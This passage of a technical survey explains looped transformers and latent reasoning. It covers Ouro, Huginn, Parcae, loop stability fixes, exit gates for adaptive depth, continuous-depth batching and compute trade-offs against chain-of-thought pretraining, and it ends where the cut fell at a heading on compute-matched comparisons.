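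A judge could help because ordinary text rarely has one correct continuation. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) raises this objection to rewards based on matching the original text. In one of Hatamizadeh and colleagues' examples, a news story about a school ornament contest breaks off at "The four winning classes will". The model reasonably predicts that a detail such as what the classes will receive comes next, but it cannot work out the prize. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict the next segment of text instead of the next token, so the reward depends less on a single word, but the document still supplies only one of many reasonable continuations.

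### The cost of thinking before every token

RLP samples 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens at each position it trains on. Each sampled token takes 8 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for a token in ordinary pretraining, so a single position can take as much computation as 44,000 ordinary tokens. Running a token through four loops takes only about as much computation as four ordinary tokens.

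Hatamizadeh and colleagues call sampling at every position prohibitive, and train on one random position per document. In their main equal-computation test, they trained for 200 steps of 512 documents each, rewarding about 100,000 positions out of 170 million tokens of text. They estimate that this used as much computation as ordinary training on 6 billion tokens. RLP averaged 43.4 percent, against 38.0 for ordinary training, although this comparison did not include post-training.

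Shorter thoughts take less compute, but with a limit of 64 tokens the average score fell to 11.5 percent, far below the 34.0 percent of the model before RLP. The score reached 38.9 percent with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 42.2 percent with 2,048, and doubling the limit to 4,096 added almost nothing.

Zelikman and colleagues reduce waiting time by extending the thoughts at every position in a passage by one token in each forward pass, but the model still has to compute every thought token. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) reduces computation by using reinforcement learning only on the tokens that matter most for reasoning and ordinary prediction on the rest.

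Writing the reasoning in advance takes much less compute than sampling it everywhere, but the amount is still significant. Wang and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of A100 processor time to produce enough text for 100 billion training tokens. If the processors ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, training the 8-billion-parameter model itself would take about 11,000 hours. Producing the added text would then take nearly twice as much processor time as the training run, though a developer could reuse the text for many models.

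### How early can written reasoning begin?

Most of these experiments started with a model that had finished or nearly finished pretraining. The clearest exceptions are the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Que and colleagues, which both relied on reasoning written by another model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tried RLP on a 12-billion-parameter model a fifth of the way through pretraining, after 4 trillion tokens. The model's overall average score doubled from 12 to 24 percent, but they got their strongest final results by applying RLP later.

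Ordinary reinforcement learning on math questions can start even earlier. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to a 1-billion-parameter model after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 2 to 18 percent. But some runs started between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, depending on the random seed.

Bringing reasoning into pretraining therefore does not require doing it in hidden states. This weakens the argument for loops based on timing alone, but loops could still use less computation. Sampling written thoughts during training takes a lot of computation, and the resulting models still write long chains when they answer. Wang and colleagues allowed theirs up to 32,000 tokens per answer. None of these experiments included a looped model trained on the same text with the same amount of computation, so they don't show how much of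 that writing hidden computation could replace.

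## How does a looped model compute without writing?

A looped model gets its extra computation by running the same layers several times on each token before it predicts the next one. It produces no text in between. Zhu and colleagues write their looped model, Ouro, as a chain of functions, read from right to left:

F⁽ᵗ⁾ = head ∘ M ∘ … ∘ M ∘ emb, with t copies of M

Here emb looks up a hidden state for each token, M is the whole stack of layers, t is the number of loops, and head turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. With t = 1, the model is an ordinary transformer.

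The smaller Ouro has 24 layers and normally uses four loops. To predict one token, it works as follows:

1. It looks up the hidden state for each token in the text.
2. The 24 layers update the hidden states, with attention drawing on earlier tokens as usual.
3. The updated states go back in at the first layer, and the same 24 layers run again with the same weights.
4. After the fourth loop, the output step predicts the next token.

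The model stores weights for only 24 of the 96 layers that each token goes through.

Looping lets the lower layers use what the higher layers computed. Take the question "Who was the mother of the author of *Emma*?" A model has to identify Jane Austen before it can look up her mother. If it identifies Austen only in a late layer, too few layers may remain to look up her mother. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) cites an experiment on such two-step questions in which sending the late result back to an earlier layer corrected up to 66 percent of these failures. A loop sends every token's result back in this way.

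### Which layers to repeat

Ouro repeats its whole stack. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a 3.5-billion-parameter model called Huginn that repeats only a core of four layers. Two layers before the core (the prelude, P) process the text x, and two layers after it (the coda, C) produce the prediction p:

- e = P(x)
- s₀ = random numbers
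- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r
- p = C(sᵣ)

R is the core, and r is the loop count. With 32 loops, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The core has about 1.5 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 2 billion, so a forward pass takes about as much computation as in an ordinary model with 1.5 × 32 + 2 = 50 billion parameters.

Geiping and colleagues kept the outer layers separate because research on ordinary transformers shows that the first and last layers differ noticeably from the rest, while the middle layers are largely interchangeable. The first few layers, for example, combine fragments of words into single concepts, which a model needs to do only once.

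Huginn's core also receives e again at every loop. A method for finding square roots shows why this can help. To find the square root of 2, the method repeatedly replaces a guess g with the average of g and 2/g. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, 1.417 and 1.414. Starting from 3, it gives 1.833, 1.462, 1.415 and 1.414. Both starts lead to the same answer, but only because the number 2 enters the calculation each time. Geiping and colleagues start from random numbers to encourage the core to learn similar rules, whose result depends on the text and not on the starting state.

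The third layout repeats only the middle layers of an ordinary transformer. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) repeats the middle third. This is close to Huginn's design, but a larger share of the layers runs only once, so each extra loop adds less computation. In a 12-layer model, running the middle four layers eight times gives 40 layers in sequence, compared with 96 for running the whole stack eight times.

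| | Ouro | Huginn | Parcae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers repeated | All | 4 of 8 | Middle third |
| Loops in training | 8, then 4 | Random, about 32 on average | Random, typically 8 on average |
| Starting state | Token lookup | Random numbers | Random numbers |
| Text enters again at each loop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction penalty | After every loop | After the last loop | After the last loop |

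### Where the idea came from

Looping is nearly as old as the transformer. In *Universal Transformers* (2018), Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues applied one shared block repeatedly to every position in a text. They added a signal for the loop number so that the block could behave differently at each loop, and they let each position stop after a different number of loops. One such model, trained jointly on 20 artificial story-question tasks, had an average error of 0.47 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for an ordinary transformer.

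ALBERT, a 2020 language model, also shared weights between layers, but did so to reduce the number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues write that interest in sharing weights then fell as models grew larger. Interest returned in 2025, partly to save memory and partly for reasoning. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) quotes one of the findings behind the revival, that on artificial problems such as addition, a block of k layers looped L times nearly matches an ordinary model with k × L layers. Looping was then tested on general text in Huginn, which was trained on 0.8 trillion tokens, and Ouro, which was trained on almost ten times as many.

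### Training the loops

Looped models train on ordinary text with the usual next-token penalty, but developers have to decide after which loops to apply it. Ouro predicts the next token after every loop, and each prediction's penalty is weighted by the probability of stopping at that loop, which a small learned component called an exit gate provides. Huginn predicts only after the last loop, but Geiping and colleagues vary the number of loops at random during training so that the model learns to work with different amounts of computation. The number is usually somewhat below the average and occasionally far above it.

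Geiping and colleagues draw one loop count at a time for all processors, because otherwise most of them would wait for the one with the most loops. Prairie and colleagues instead draw a count for each sequence of text, which reduced sudden jumps in the penalty. In a 140-million-parameter model, this also lowered the penalty with one loop from 8.99 to 3.38, while the penalty with eight loops barely changed, from 2.97 to 2.98.

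The backward pass needs the intermediate results of every loop it goes through, so its memory use grows with their number. Geiping and colleagues run it through only the last eight loops. In a 32-loop pass, the first 24 loops affect the prediction but don't directly contribute to the correction of the core's weights. That correction still applies to them because all the loops share the same weights. The prelude also keeps learning because its output enters every loop. Prairie and colleagues run the backward pass through half the average number of loops.

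Looping can also take more memory when the model answers. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that standard software stores separate attention keys and values for each loop, so four loops need four times the cache of one. Geiping and colleagues reduced Huginn's cache by storing keys and values for only four loops and having later loops overwrite earlier ones. Huginn scored 5.86 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, compared with 5.63 in its standard setup, though they had not trained it to share the cache.

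### Why loops destabilize training

Small errors compound when the same layers run repeatedly. A disturbance that grows by 10 percent per loop doubles after eight loops and is 21 times as large after 32. One that shrinks by 10 percent per loop falls to 3 percent of its original size after 32 loops, and useful signals can fade in the same way.

Ouro's developers cut the loops from eight to four after the penalty spiked and gradients oscillated during the first stage of pretraining, which was planned at 3 trillion tokens. They suspected that gradients were compounding across the loops, but did not isolate the cause. They also increased the batch size from 4 million to 8 million tokens, kept the learning rate low and weakened the term that spreads the exit gate's choices across loops. Because they settled on four loops largely for stability, their choice is weak evidence that more loops would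 not have helped.

Huginn's first two large runs failed in other ways, although every setup had worked in small tests:

- **First run:** The hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical, so the model predicted the same thing everywhere. Each loop had mixed the tokens together a little more.
- **Second run:** The model recovered from the same problem early on, but learned to ignore the state coming from the previous loop. Its perplexity was the same with 1 loop as with 32.

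The third run succeeded. Geiping and colleagues rescaled the hidden state before and after each part of a layer, used a learned matrix to combine the state with the text, and cut the learning rate to a tenth. The second failure is easy to miss because the penalty can keep falling while the loops do nothing. Developers therefore need to compare predictions at several loop counts during training.

### Limiting the state: Parcae

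Later work has looked for more specific causes. Prairie and colleagues write one loop as

hₜ₊₁ = A hₜ + B e + R(hₜ, e)

where h is the hidden state, A controls how much of it carries over, B controls how much of the text enters, and R stands for everything the transformer layers add. They then drop R to get a system they can analyze. What matters is the largest factor by which repeated multiplication by A stretches the state.

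Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, and each loop multiplies it by A and then adds 1 for the text. With A = 0.9, the state levels off at 10. With A = 1, it grows by 1 per loop forever. With A = 1.1, it passes 200 after 32 loops. Some earlier models simply added the text to the state, which corresponds to A = 1. Huginn uses a learned matrix, with no limit on A. In Prairie and colleagues' tests, the failed runs had learned a factor of 1 or more, while the successful runs stayed below 1.

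Parcae replaces A with one carry-over factor for each number in the hidden state, computed as exp(−Δ × exp(a)). Training can change a and the positive step size Δ, but the factor always stays between 0 and 1. Parcae also normalizes the text's contribution, which prevented spikes late in training. Of five learning rates between 0.0002 and 0.001, a basic looped model trained successfully only at the lowest, a looped model with Huginn-style rescaling at the lowest two, and Parcae at all five. Keeping the factor below 1 guarantees stability only in the simplified system, because the attention and feed-forward blocks in R could still make the state grow.

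### Shrinking each contribution: Loop-μP

*Loop-μP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how the updates that layers add to the hidden state accumulate. In an untrained ordinary transformer, these updates point in nearly unrelated directions and partly cancel, so 64 updates of length 1 add up to a length of about 8, the square root of 64. A looped layer uses the same weights each time, so its updates tend to point the same way, and their combined length can grow in proportion to the number of loops.

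Developers often divide the updates in deep models by the square root of the number of layers. Wang, Li and colleagues show that this does not shrink the updates enough for loops. With N loops, they divide each update by N and leave the learning rate unchanged. They prove this scaling is right for simplified linear networks and argue for it in transformers under further assumptions.

They then trained transformers with 12, 24 and 48 layers and up to eight loops, for a maximum of 384 layers in sequence. With the division, the same base learning rate, 0.00125, worked best at every loop count, so developers don't need to search for a new one each time they change the number of loops. Without it, the best learning rate for the 12-layer model fell to 0.00075 at eight loops, and runs at 0.003 or above failed with four or more loops. But each run used only 10 billion tokens, so the results don't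 show whether the rule would have kept Ouro stable at eight loops over trillions of tokens.

### Removing the repeated push: source-centered state evolution

In *Looped Transformers with Source-Centered State Evolution*, Kim, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) question whether the text should be added at every loop. If the state is already good, adding the text again can move it away from that point, and these shifts may accumulate over many loops.

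Their model computes a reference point from the text once, called an anchor, and then loops only on the state's distance from it, Δ:

Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + 0.5 × G(Δₜ), with G(0) = 0

G is the shared block. If Δ is 0, the state is at the anchor and further loops leave it there. Otherwise, further loops can still move it. The text affects the result through the anchor and the state's starting distance from it.

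Kim and colleagues trained their models with one to eight loops and tested them with up to 48. In their main comparison, this design had lower perplexity than the other looped designs at every loop count. The gains were clearest when they ran many more loops than in training. But their largest models had only 139 million parameters, and they found that the repeated push can help, hurt or make no difference. The result also complicates Geiping and colleagues' argument for feeding in the text at every loop. Ouro doesn't feed it in at every loop either, though it runs four loops, so a bad starting point has less time to cause problems.

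### Solving for the end of the loop: Attractor Models

For most tokens, the hidden state of a looped model eventually settles at a fixed point, where another loop no longer changes it. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) uses this to avoid choosing a loop count. In its Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer produces an initial output state, and a smaller looped module refines it until the state almost stops changing. A numerical solver speeds up the search for the fixed point.

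This also changes the backward pass. Take a one-number loop, y ← 0.2y + w, where w is a weight. It settles at y = w / 0.8, so increasing w by 1 raises the result by 1.25. In an ordinary looped model, the backward pass would compute this 1.25 by going back through every loop and adding 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on. At a fixed point, the formula 1 / (1 − 0.2) gives the same total directly.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad simplify further and keep only the first term, 1, so training needs memory for just one step of the looped module, however many it ran. The approximation is good only when the state settles quickly. If 0.2 were 0.9, the true value would be 10 and the approximation would still be 1.

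During training, the first transformer's proposals moved closer to the fixed point, until the researchers could remove the solver at inference with little loss of quality. Removing it reduces the compute needed to run the model. It also means the gain did not depend on hidden computation at inference, because the solver's loop had mainly helped train the layers before it.

These remedies address different problems, and a developer could combine some of them. None of the experiments used nearly as much training data as Ouro, which trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Parcae's largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens.

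### A hidden thought before each token

Zeng and colleagues add computation by lengthening the sequence instead of repeating layers at one position. After each token, their model feeds its hidden state back in as a continuous thought, which has its own position in the sequence. This takes two passes per token, as two loops would, but later tokens can attend to both the original token and the thought, as if the model had written an extra word. In a comparison of 1.4-billion-parameter models at equal computation per answer, this design averaged 52.3 percent, against 49.8 percent for two loops.

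Continuous thoughts are harder to train than loops because each thought depends on the ones before it. A looped model can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, since each loop uses only the results of the previous loop. A model that produced a continuous thought after every token would have to compute thousands of them in sequence. Coconut, introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), runs n + 1 passes in sequence for n thoughts. That is feasible for a few thoughts after a question, but not for one after every token in pretraining.

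Zeng and colleagues get around this with Jacobi iteration, a method for solving many linked equations by guessing all the answers and then improving them together:

1. Run the model on the text alone and take each token's last hidden state as a first guess at its thought.
2. Insert each guess after its token, which doubles the length of the sequence.
3. Run the model on the longer sequence to get new guesses for all the thoughts at once.
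4. Repeat the update for two, three or four rounds in total, chosen at random.
5. Run the model once more and apply the next-token penalty at the thoughts.

The first thought depends only on the text, so it is correct almost immediately, and each round then makes the next thought correct. Computing every thought exactly for 2,048 tokens would therefore take about 2,000 rounds. In practice, the guesses soon change very little, and in a test with a small model, using more than three rounds brought almost no improvement. Even with three rounds, training processes nine times as many positions as one ordinary pass: one set for the first guess, six for the updates and two for the final run.

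Tirosh and colleagues avoid the repeated rounds by taking the extra inputs from another model. An existing language model reads the training text and computes probabilities for the next token at every position. The new model receives the top 1,024 of these as an extra input with each token and learns to predict both the next token and the next set of probabilities. Because these inputs are available in advance, the model can train on all positions in parallel. When it answers, it uses its own predicted probabilities instead. The researchers switch to these for the last 10 percent of training so that the model learns to handle its own errors.

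### Recurrence in depth and recurrence across steps

Loops and continuous thoughts both add hidden computation but differ in how far that computation can continue. In an ordinary transformer, information from the top layer gets back to the bottom only through the tokens the model writes. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

A loop also sends information from the top layer back to the bottom, but only while the model processes a single token. After the last loop, the model writes that token and starts the next one from the first loop. Later tokens can use earlier tokens' hidden states, but only from the same or an earlier stage of the loop. The longest chain of hidden steps in the smaller Ouro is therefore 96 layers, however many tokens it writes. To build on the final result of those layers, the model has to write it out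 as tokens.

A continuous thought carries the top layer's state into the next step, so later thoughts can build on earlier ones. This chain continues even when the model writes words between thoughts, because attention lets each new thought draw on the previous one. The table compares the longest hidden chain in a 24-layer model that writes 100 tokens.

| Design | Longest hidden chain |
|---|---|
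| Ordinary transformer | 24 layers |
| Four loops per token | 96 layers |
| One continuous thought per token | About 2,400 layers |

A model may not learn to use the whole chain. Zeng and colleagues used at most four rounds of updates in training, so no hidden chain was longer than six passes through the model. Tirosh and colleagues tested the effect of such shortcuts on a task that requires tracking the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. An ordinary two-layer transformer could follow only six shuffles, even with eight times the training. A model of the same depth that fed its output back at each step, and was trained step by step, solved every length up to the 16 used in training. The researchers then trained a third model in parallel on the second model's outputs, and it was right 96 percent of the time after 32 shuffles. When they used the ordinary transformer's outputs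 instead, the new model learned to pass information forward well enough to follow 12 shuffles, but it failed beyond 16.

Developers can also mix the two designs. Without retraining Huginn, Geiping and colleagues started its loop for each new token from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers. This carries hidden state across tokens, so the chain continues after the model writes a word. The state settled one or two loops sooner on average. But they had trained Huginn to reach the same result from any starting point, and the more fully it does so, the less the carried state can affect the answer.

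## How does a model learn how long to compute?

Most looped models run the same number of loops for every token, although many tokens gain nothing from the extra loops. With adaptive computation, a model learns how many loops to run for each token. It could then run one loop for a predictable word and four for the result of a calculation, much as a reasoning model writes a longer chain of thought for a harder problem.

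### From recurrent networks to PonderNet

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced a method that lets the network learn how many updates to make for each item, with a penalty during training for the time taken. With this method, networks easily learned to solve some artificial problems that they could not otherwise solve. But the results were quite sensitive to the size of the penalty, which sets the trade-off between accuracy and speed, and Graves had no automatic way to choose it.

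PonderNet, which Banino, Balaguer and Blundell published in 2021, outputs a probability of stopping after each step. Training weights each step's prediction penalty by the overall chance that the network stops at that step. A second term pulls these chances toward a geometric distribution, in which every step the network reaches has the same probability of being the last. If that probability is 0.3 and the limit is four steps, the target chances are 0.30, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.34, with the last step taking the remainder. Developers still have to choose that probability, but it now describes how many steps they expect the network to take.

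### Ouro's exit gate

Ouro's exit gate follows PonderNet's design. After loop t, the gate takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's hidden state hₜ and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

λₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

Here w and b are learned, σ is the squeezing function, and λₜ is the probability of stopping after loop t if the model has got that far. The probability of stopping at exactly loop t also depends on the earlier loops:

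- p(t) = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁), for loops 1 to 3
- p(4) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × (1 − λ₃)

The fourth loop takes all the remaining probability because the model has to stop there. Suppose the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 for one token:

| Loop | Gate output | Chance of getting this far | Chance of stopping here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
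| 3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 4 | Forced exit | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The mean depth is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.16 = 2.36 loops. When the model answers, it stops at the first loop where the running total of these probabilities reaches a threshold, rather than picking a loop at random. A threshold of 0.5 stops this token at loop 2, and a threshold of 0.9 stops it at loop 4 because the total is only 0.84 after loop 3. The operator can change the threshold at any time to trade accuracy for speed without retraining.

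### Why the gate needs an entropy term

In pretraining, Zhu and colleagues train the gate and the rest of the model together. For each token, the loss is

L = Σ p(t) × ℓₜ − β × H(p), with H(p) = −Σ p(t) × log p(t)

where ℓₜ is the next-token penalty after loop t. H is the entropy of the stopping distribution. It is 0 when all the probability is on one loop and reaches its maximum, log 4 = 1.39, when the four loops are equally likely. In the example it is 1.32. The constant β, which was 0.1 early in pretraining and 0.05 later, sets how strongly training rewards a spread.

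Without the entropy term, the gate drifts toward always using the last loop. Later loops usually predict a little better, so training shifts probability toward them. Their predictions then count for more in the loss, so they improve further and receive still more probability. Eventually the gate puts all the probability on loop 4 and no longer distinguishes easy tokens from hard ones.

With the term included, the loss for fixed penalties is lowest when each loop's probability is proportional to exp(−ℓₜ / β). Suppose one token's penalties after the four loops are 2.00, 1.50, 1.30 and 1.28. With β = 0, all the probability goes to loop 4, even though its penalty is only 0.02 lower than loop 3's. With β = 0.05, loop 3 gets 40 percent and loop 4 gets 59 percent. If a second token has the same penalty after every loop, each loop gets 25 percent. At a threshold of 0.5, the first token would run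 all four loops and the second would stop after two. The gate can only approximate these probabilities, because it has to estimate them from the hidden state without access to the correct next token.

However, this loss doesn't penalize extra loops. PonderNet's geometric distribution favors stopping early, while the entropy term favors an even spread across loop counts. Zhu and colleagues chose the entropy term so that the gate would respond to the input's difficulty rather than to a general preference for shallow computation.

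### Training the gate on measured improvement

After pretraining, Zhu and colleagues freeze the model and train only the gate. They measure how much each loop lowered a token's penalty compared with the loop before, counting any increase as zero. This improvement I sets a target for the probability of continuing:

target = σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

The target is 0.99 if the penalty fell by 0.1, and 0.5 if it fell by 0.005. By this formula, the target never falls below 0.44, even when a loop brought no improvement, so it can strongly favor continuing but only slightly favor stopping. The gate's own loss penalizes both stopping while the loops are still helping and continuing after they have stalled.

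On MMLU, the smaller Ouro scored about 66 percent with the specially trained gate at an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 64 percent with the gate from pretraining alone. The gate saves a modest amount of computation over a fixed depth, since running three loops on every question gave 66.7 percent and running four gave 67.5. Stopping when the hidden state barely changes between loops, which requires no gate, came within 1 or 2 points of the specially trained gate at an average of two to three loops.

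### Do gates find the hard tokens?

A gate could save computation by settling on a good average depth, without learning which inputs are hard. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, using arithmetic expressions of up to 10 operations, where the number of operations directly measures difficulty. They trained small transformers with four layers and up to six loops. The gates learned to use more depth for harder expressions. But when the training term pulled strongly toward a preset distribution, linear gates used nearly the same depth for every expression.

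Popescu and colleagues also trained models without a gate. They gave each loop's prediction a fixed weight during training, the same for every input and larger for early loops. After training, they added a simple rule that stopped the looping once the model's first choice led its second by a wide enough margin. The table shows the average number of loops each approach needed to reach a given accuracy.

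| Approach | Loops for 95 percent | Loops for 98 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, stop when confident | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Linear gate, as in Ouro | 2.80 | Not reached |
| Larger gate with two layers | 3.58 | Not reached |

The cause was mostly how the models were trained, not the gates' ability to judge when to stop. When the researchers froze a model trained with fixed weights on each loop's prediction and fitted a new gate to it, the gate stopped early with little loss of accuracy. A new gate fitted to a model that had trained jointly with a gate did no better than the original gate. During joint training, the gate also sets how much each loop's prediction counts, so some loops can end up predicting poorly. Ouro's final stage of gate training can't repair this because it leaves the rest of the model frozen.

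These were tiny models on an artificial task. The gap was smaller on a second task, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Both methods reached 99.6 percent there, with the confidence rule averaging 1.30 loops and the linear gate 1.77.

The researchers then compared Ouro's released gate with the best of several simple rules on six benchmarks and both model sizes. In 3 of the 12 cases, the simple rule was more accurate and used fewer loops, and in 2 cases the gate was more accurate and used fewer loops. Most of the accuracy differences were under 1 point. Choosing the best rule for each benchmark gave the simple rules some advantage, although the researchers used separate data to choose it. Varying the depth by input generally worked better than giving every input the same depth. Ouro's gate therefore learns something about difficulty, but mostly what the model's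 confidence already shows.

### Other ways to choose the depth

Mixture-of-Recursions (Bae et al., 2025) fixes the computation budget in advance. A small component called a router scores the tokens, and only a set number of the highest-scoring ones go on to the next loop. This makes the amount of computation predictable, but a passage full of hard tokens gets no more computation than an easy one. Zeng, Hao and colleagues argue in *Pretraining with Token-Level Adaptive Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) that such limits keep a model from exploring better ways to divide its computation.

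Their own model produces a variable number of hidden thoughts before each token, and after each thought a router gives the probability of continuing. The model stops computing for a token once the chance of reaching the next step falls below a threshold. With the gate outputs from the earlier example, the chance of reaching step 4 is 0.16, so a threshold of 0.2 would end the computation after step 3. The model then predicts from a weighted average of the hidden states, with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The last weight includes the 0.16 that would have gone to step 4.

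Zeng, Hao and colleagues discourage wasted steps by penalizing the model for continuing, in proportion to the probability it already gives the correct token. Leaving out two constants, a 0.8 probability of continuing incurs a penalty of 0.72 if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, but only 0.08 if that probability is 0.1. They based this penalty on a test of a model without adaptive stopping, in which another step helped uncertain predictions most and sometimes made confident ones worse.

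Dropping tokens also saves computation during training, whereas Ouro runs every loop for every token in pretraining. A 1.4-billion-parameter model with up to three hidden thoughts per token had lower perplexity than the same group's earlier model with continuous thoughts. Training it took 7.5 × 10²⁰ operations, compared with 17.5 × 10²⁰ for the earlier model.

Adaptive stopping accounts for only part of that saving. The earlier model needed several rounds of guesses to train its thoughts in parallel. The new model avoids these rounds by letting each thought use only thoughts from the same or an earlier step, at the current token and the tokens before it. As a result, the longest hidden chain doesn't grow with the length of the text, as in a looped model.

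You et al. (September 2026) built a model that loops only on tokens that benefit, and trained its stopping component together with the rest of the model. Whenever a token stops, the training software runs one more loop to measure whether it would have helped. The tokens with the largest gains, which together make up 99 percent of the total gain, get the label "continue". Giving that label to every token with any gain lowered average AIME accuracy by 1.9 points, probably because tiny gains are mostly noise. Treating all wrong decisions as equally serious lowered it by 3.6 points.

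With a limit of two loops per token, this model averaged 1.23 loops and scored 15.5 percent on recent AIME contests, compared with 12.0 percent for the ordinary model. With a limit of eight, it averaged 2.22 loops and scored 16.2 percent. In one mathematics answer and one programming answer, the explanatory sentences received more loops than the formulas and the final code. In the programming answer, the average fell from 3.31 loops in the reasoning to 1.04 in the code. Two answers are too few to show a general pattern, but the model may do its planning in the sentences and mostly carry out the plan in the code.

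You and colleagues also found that Ouro's pretraining method failed when they applied it to a finished model. The gate collapsed in the opposite direction, stopping every token after the first loop, probably because the finished model already predicted well after one pass while its second pass was untrained. They had to train all the loops with equal weight before adding the gate.

### Running more loops than in training

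A chain of thought can grow to thousands of tokens for a hard problem, while Ouro's gate allows only one to four loops. Running more loops than in training would remove that limit, but it made Ouro worse on most tests. The table shows accuracy in percent at different fixed numbers of loops. Zhu and colleagues trained the "Thinking" versions to write out their reasoning, and OlympiadBench is a set of competition problems in mathematics and science.

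| Model and test | 1 loop | 3 loops | 4 loops | 5 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 64.5 |
| Ouro 2.6B, MMLU | 51.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 66.8 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 39.3 |

The larger model lost only 2 points on MMLU at eight loops, but its Thinking version lost 37 points on OlympiadBench. Slightly worse predictions can add up over the long written solution that a competition problem requires, whereas an MMLU question only requires choosing one of four answers. Ouro began pretraining with eight loops but evidently lost the ability to use more than four during trillions of tokens of later training at four. However, the models' responses to harmful requests kept getting safer beyond four loops.

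The model that You and colleagues built was more robust. When they raised the limit from 8 loops to 12 without retraining, the average depth rose from 2.22 to 2.72 but accuracy stayed at 16.2 percent, so the extra computation was wasted. Lowering the limit to 4 cut accuracy to 13.4 percent, well below the 15.8 percent of a model trained with that limit.

Huginn, the model by Geiping and colleagues, was trained with a randomly varying loop count, so it has no sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar depths. It has no gate, but it can stop when its state or its predictions barely change from one loop to the next. This often happens early. In one batch of 64 tokens from chat requests, 29 had stopped by the eighth loop, compared with a training average of 32 loops. Further loops then change little, so running Huginn for longer does not necessarily make it reason further.

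### Tokens at different depths in one batch

Stopping early doesn't automatically make a model faster. Standard software for serving many requests in one batch is built to run every token through the same layers. If one token stops after two loops and another needs four, the first either waits or leaves an empty place in the batch. When reading the weights from memory takes most of the time, a half-empty batch takes almost as long as a full one.

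A looped model can avoid this problem because every loop uses the same weights, so a token on its first loop can share a pass with a token on its fourth. An ordinary transformer that stops early can't do this, because its layers all have different weights. Bae and colleagues proposed this scheduling method, continuous depth batching, and estimated its benefit by simulation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) built the first complete version in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*. In one pass, their system processed a batch of 64 tokens, with 29 on their first loop, 1 on its second and 34 on their fourth.

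They had to solve three further problems:

- **Layers outside the loop.** A new token can fill an empty place only after the old one has gone through the output step and the next has gone through any layers before the loop. This is cheap in Ouro, but half of Huginn's layers are outside its loop. Huginn ran faster when the batch was simply allowed to shrink.
- **Missing attention values.** A token that stops at loop 2 leaves no stored keys and values for loops 3 and 4, which later tokens may need. The system can copy its last values into the gaps, or keep only one set per token and overwrite it at each loop.
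- **Late decisions.** The processor that assembles batches learns who has stopped only when a loop ends, which leaves the graphics chip idle. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore let the gate decide one loop ahead. They found that this did not reduce accuracy, though every token must now run at least two loops.

Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro can store only the last loop's values while it writes its answer, which cuts the cache to a quarter of its size. Accuracy barely changed on GSM8K, at 78.9 percent, but fell by 2 points on a harder mathematics test. Storing only the first loop's values cut GSM8K accuracy to 18.7 percent. While reading the prompt, the model needed separate values for all four loops.

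The possible speedup depends on the average number of loops per token. If Ouro averaged 2.36 loops, as in the worked example, it could write the answer at most 4 / 2.36 = 1.69 times as fast as with four loops. Reading the prompt still takes all four loops. If reading took a fifth of the total time with four loops, the overall speedup would be at most 1.49.

In tests on three kinds of request, Ouro produced 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as at full depth, reaching 96 to 99 percent of the estimated maximum. Huginn produced 1.30 to 1.37 times as many as at its own full depth, reaching 83 to 96 percent of its estimated maximum. The tests used a single chip and replayed stopping decisions recorded in advance, so the gains might differ in a large commercial service.

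These figures compare each looped model with itself at full depth, not with an ordinary transformer. You et al. compared their adaptive model with an ordinary transformer, using a similar batching method. With a limit of two loops, the adaptive model used 22 percent more computation per token and took 30 to 34 percent longer to answer AIME problems.

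## What does looping gain when computation is counted equally?

A looped model can outscore an ordinary model of the same size just because it does more computation on each token. Testing whether looping itself helps requires a compute-matched comparison, in which the ordinary model uses the same amount of computation but has extra layers with their own weights. Ouro's best-known results instead compare it with models that differ in size, training text and total computation.

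### Ouro against larger models

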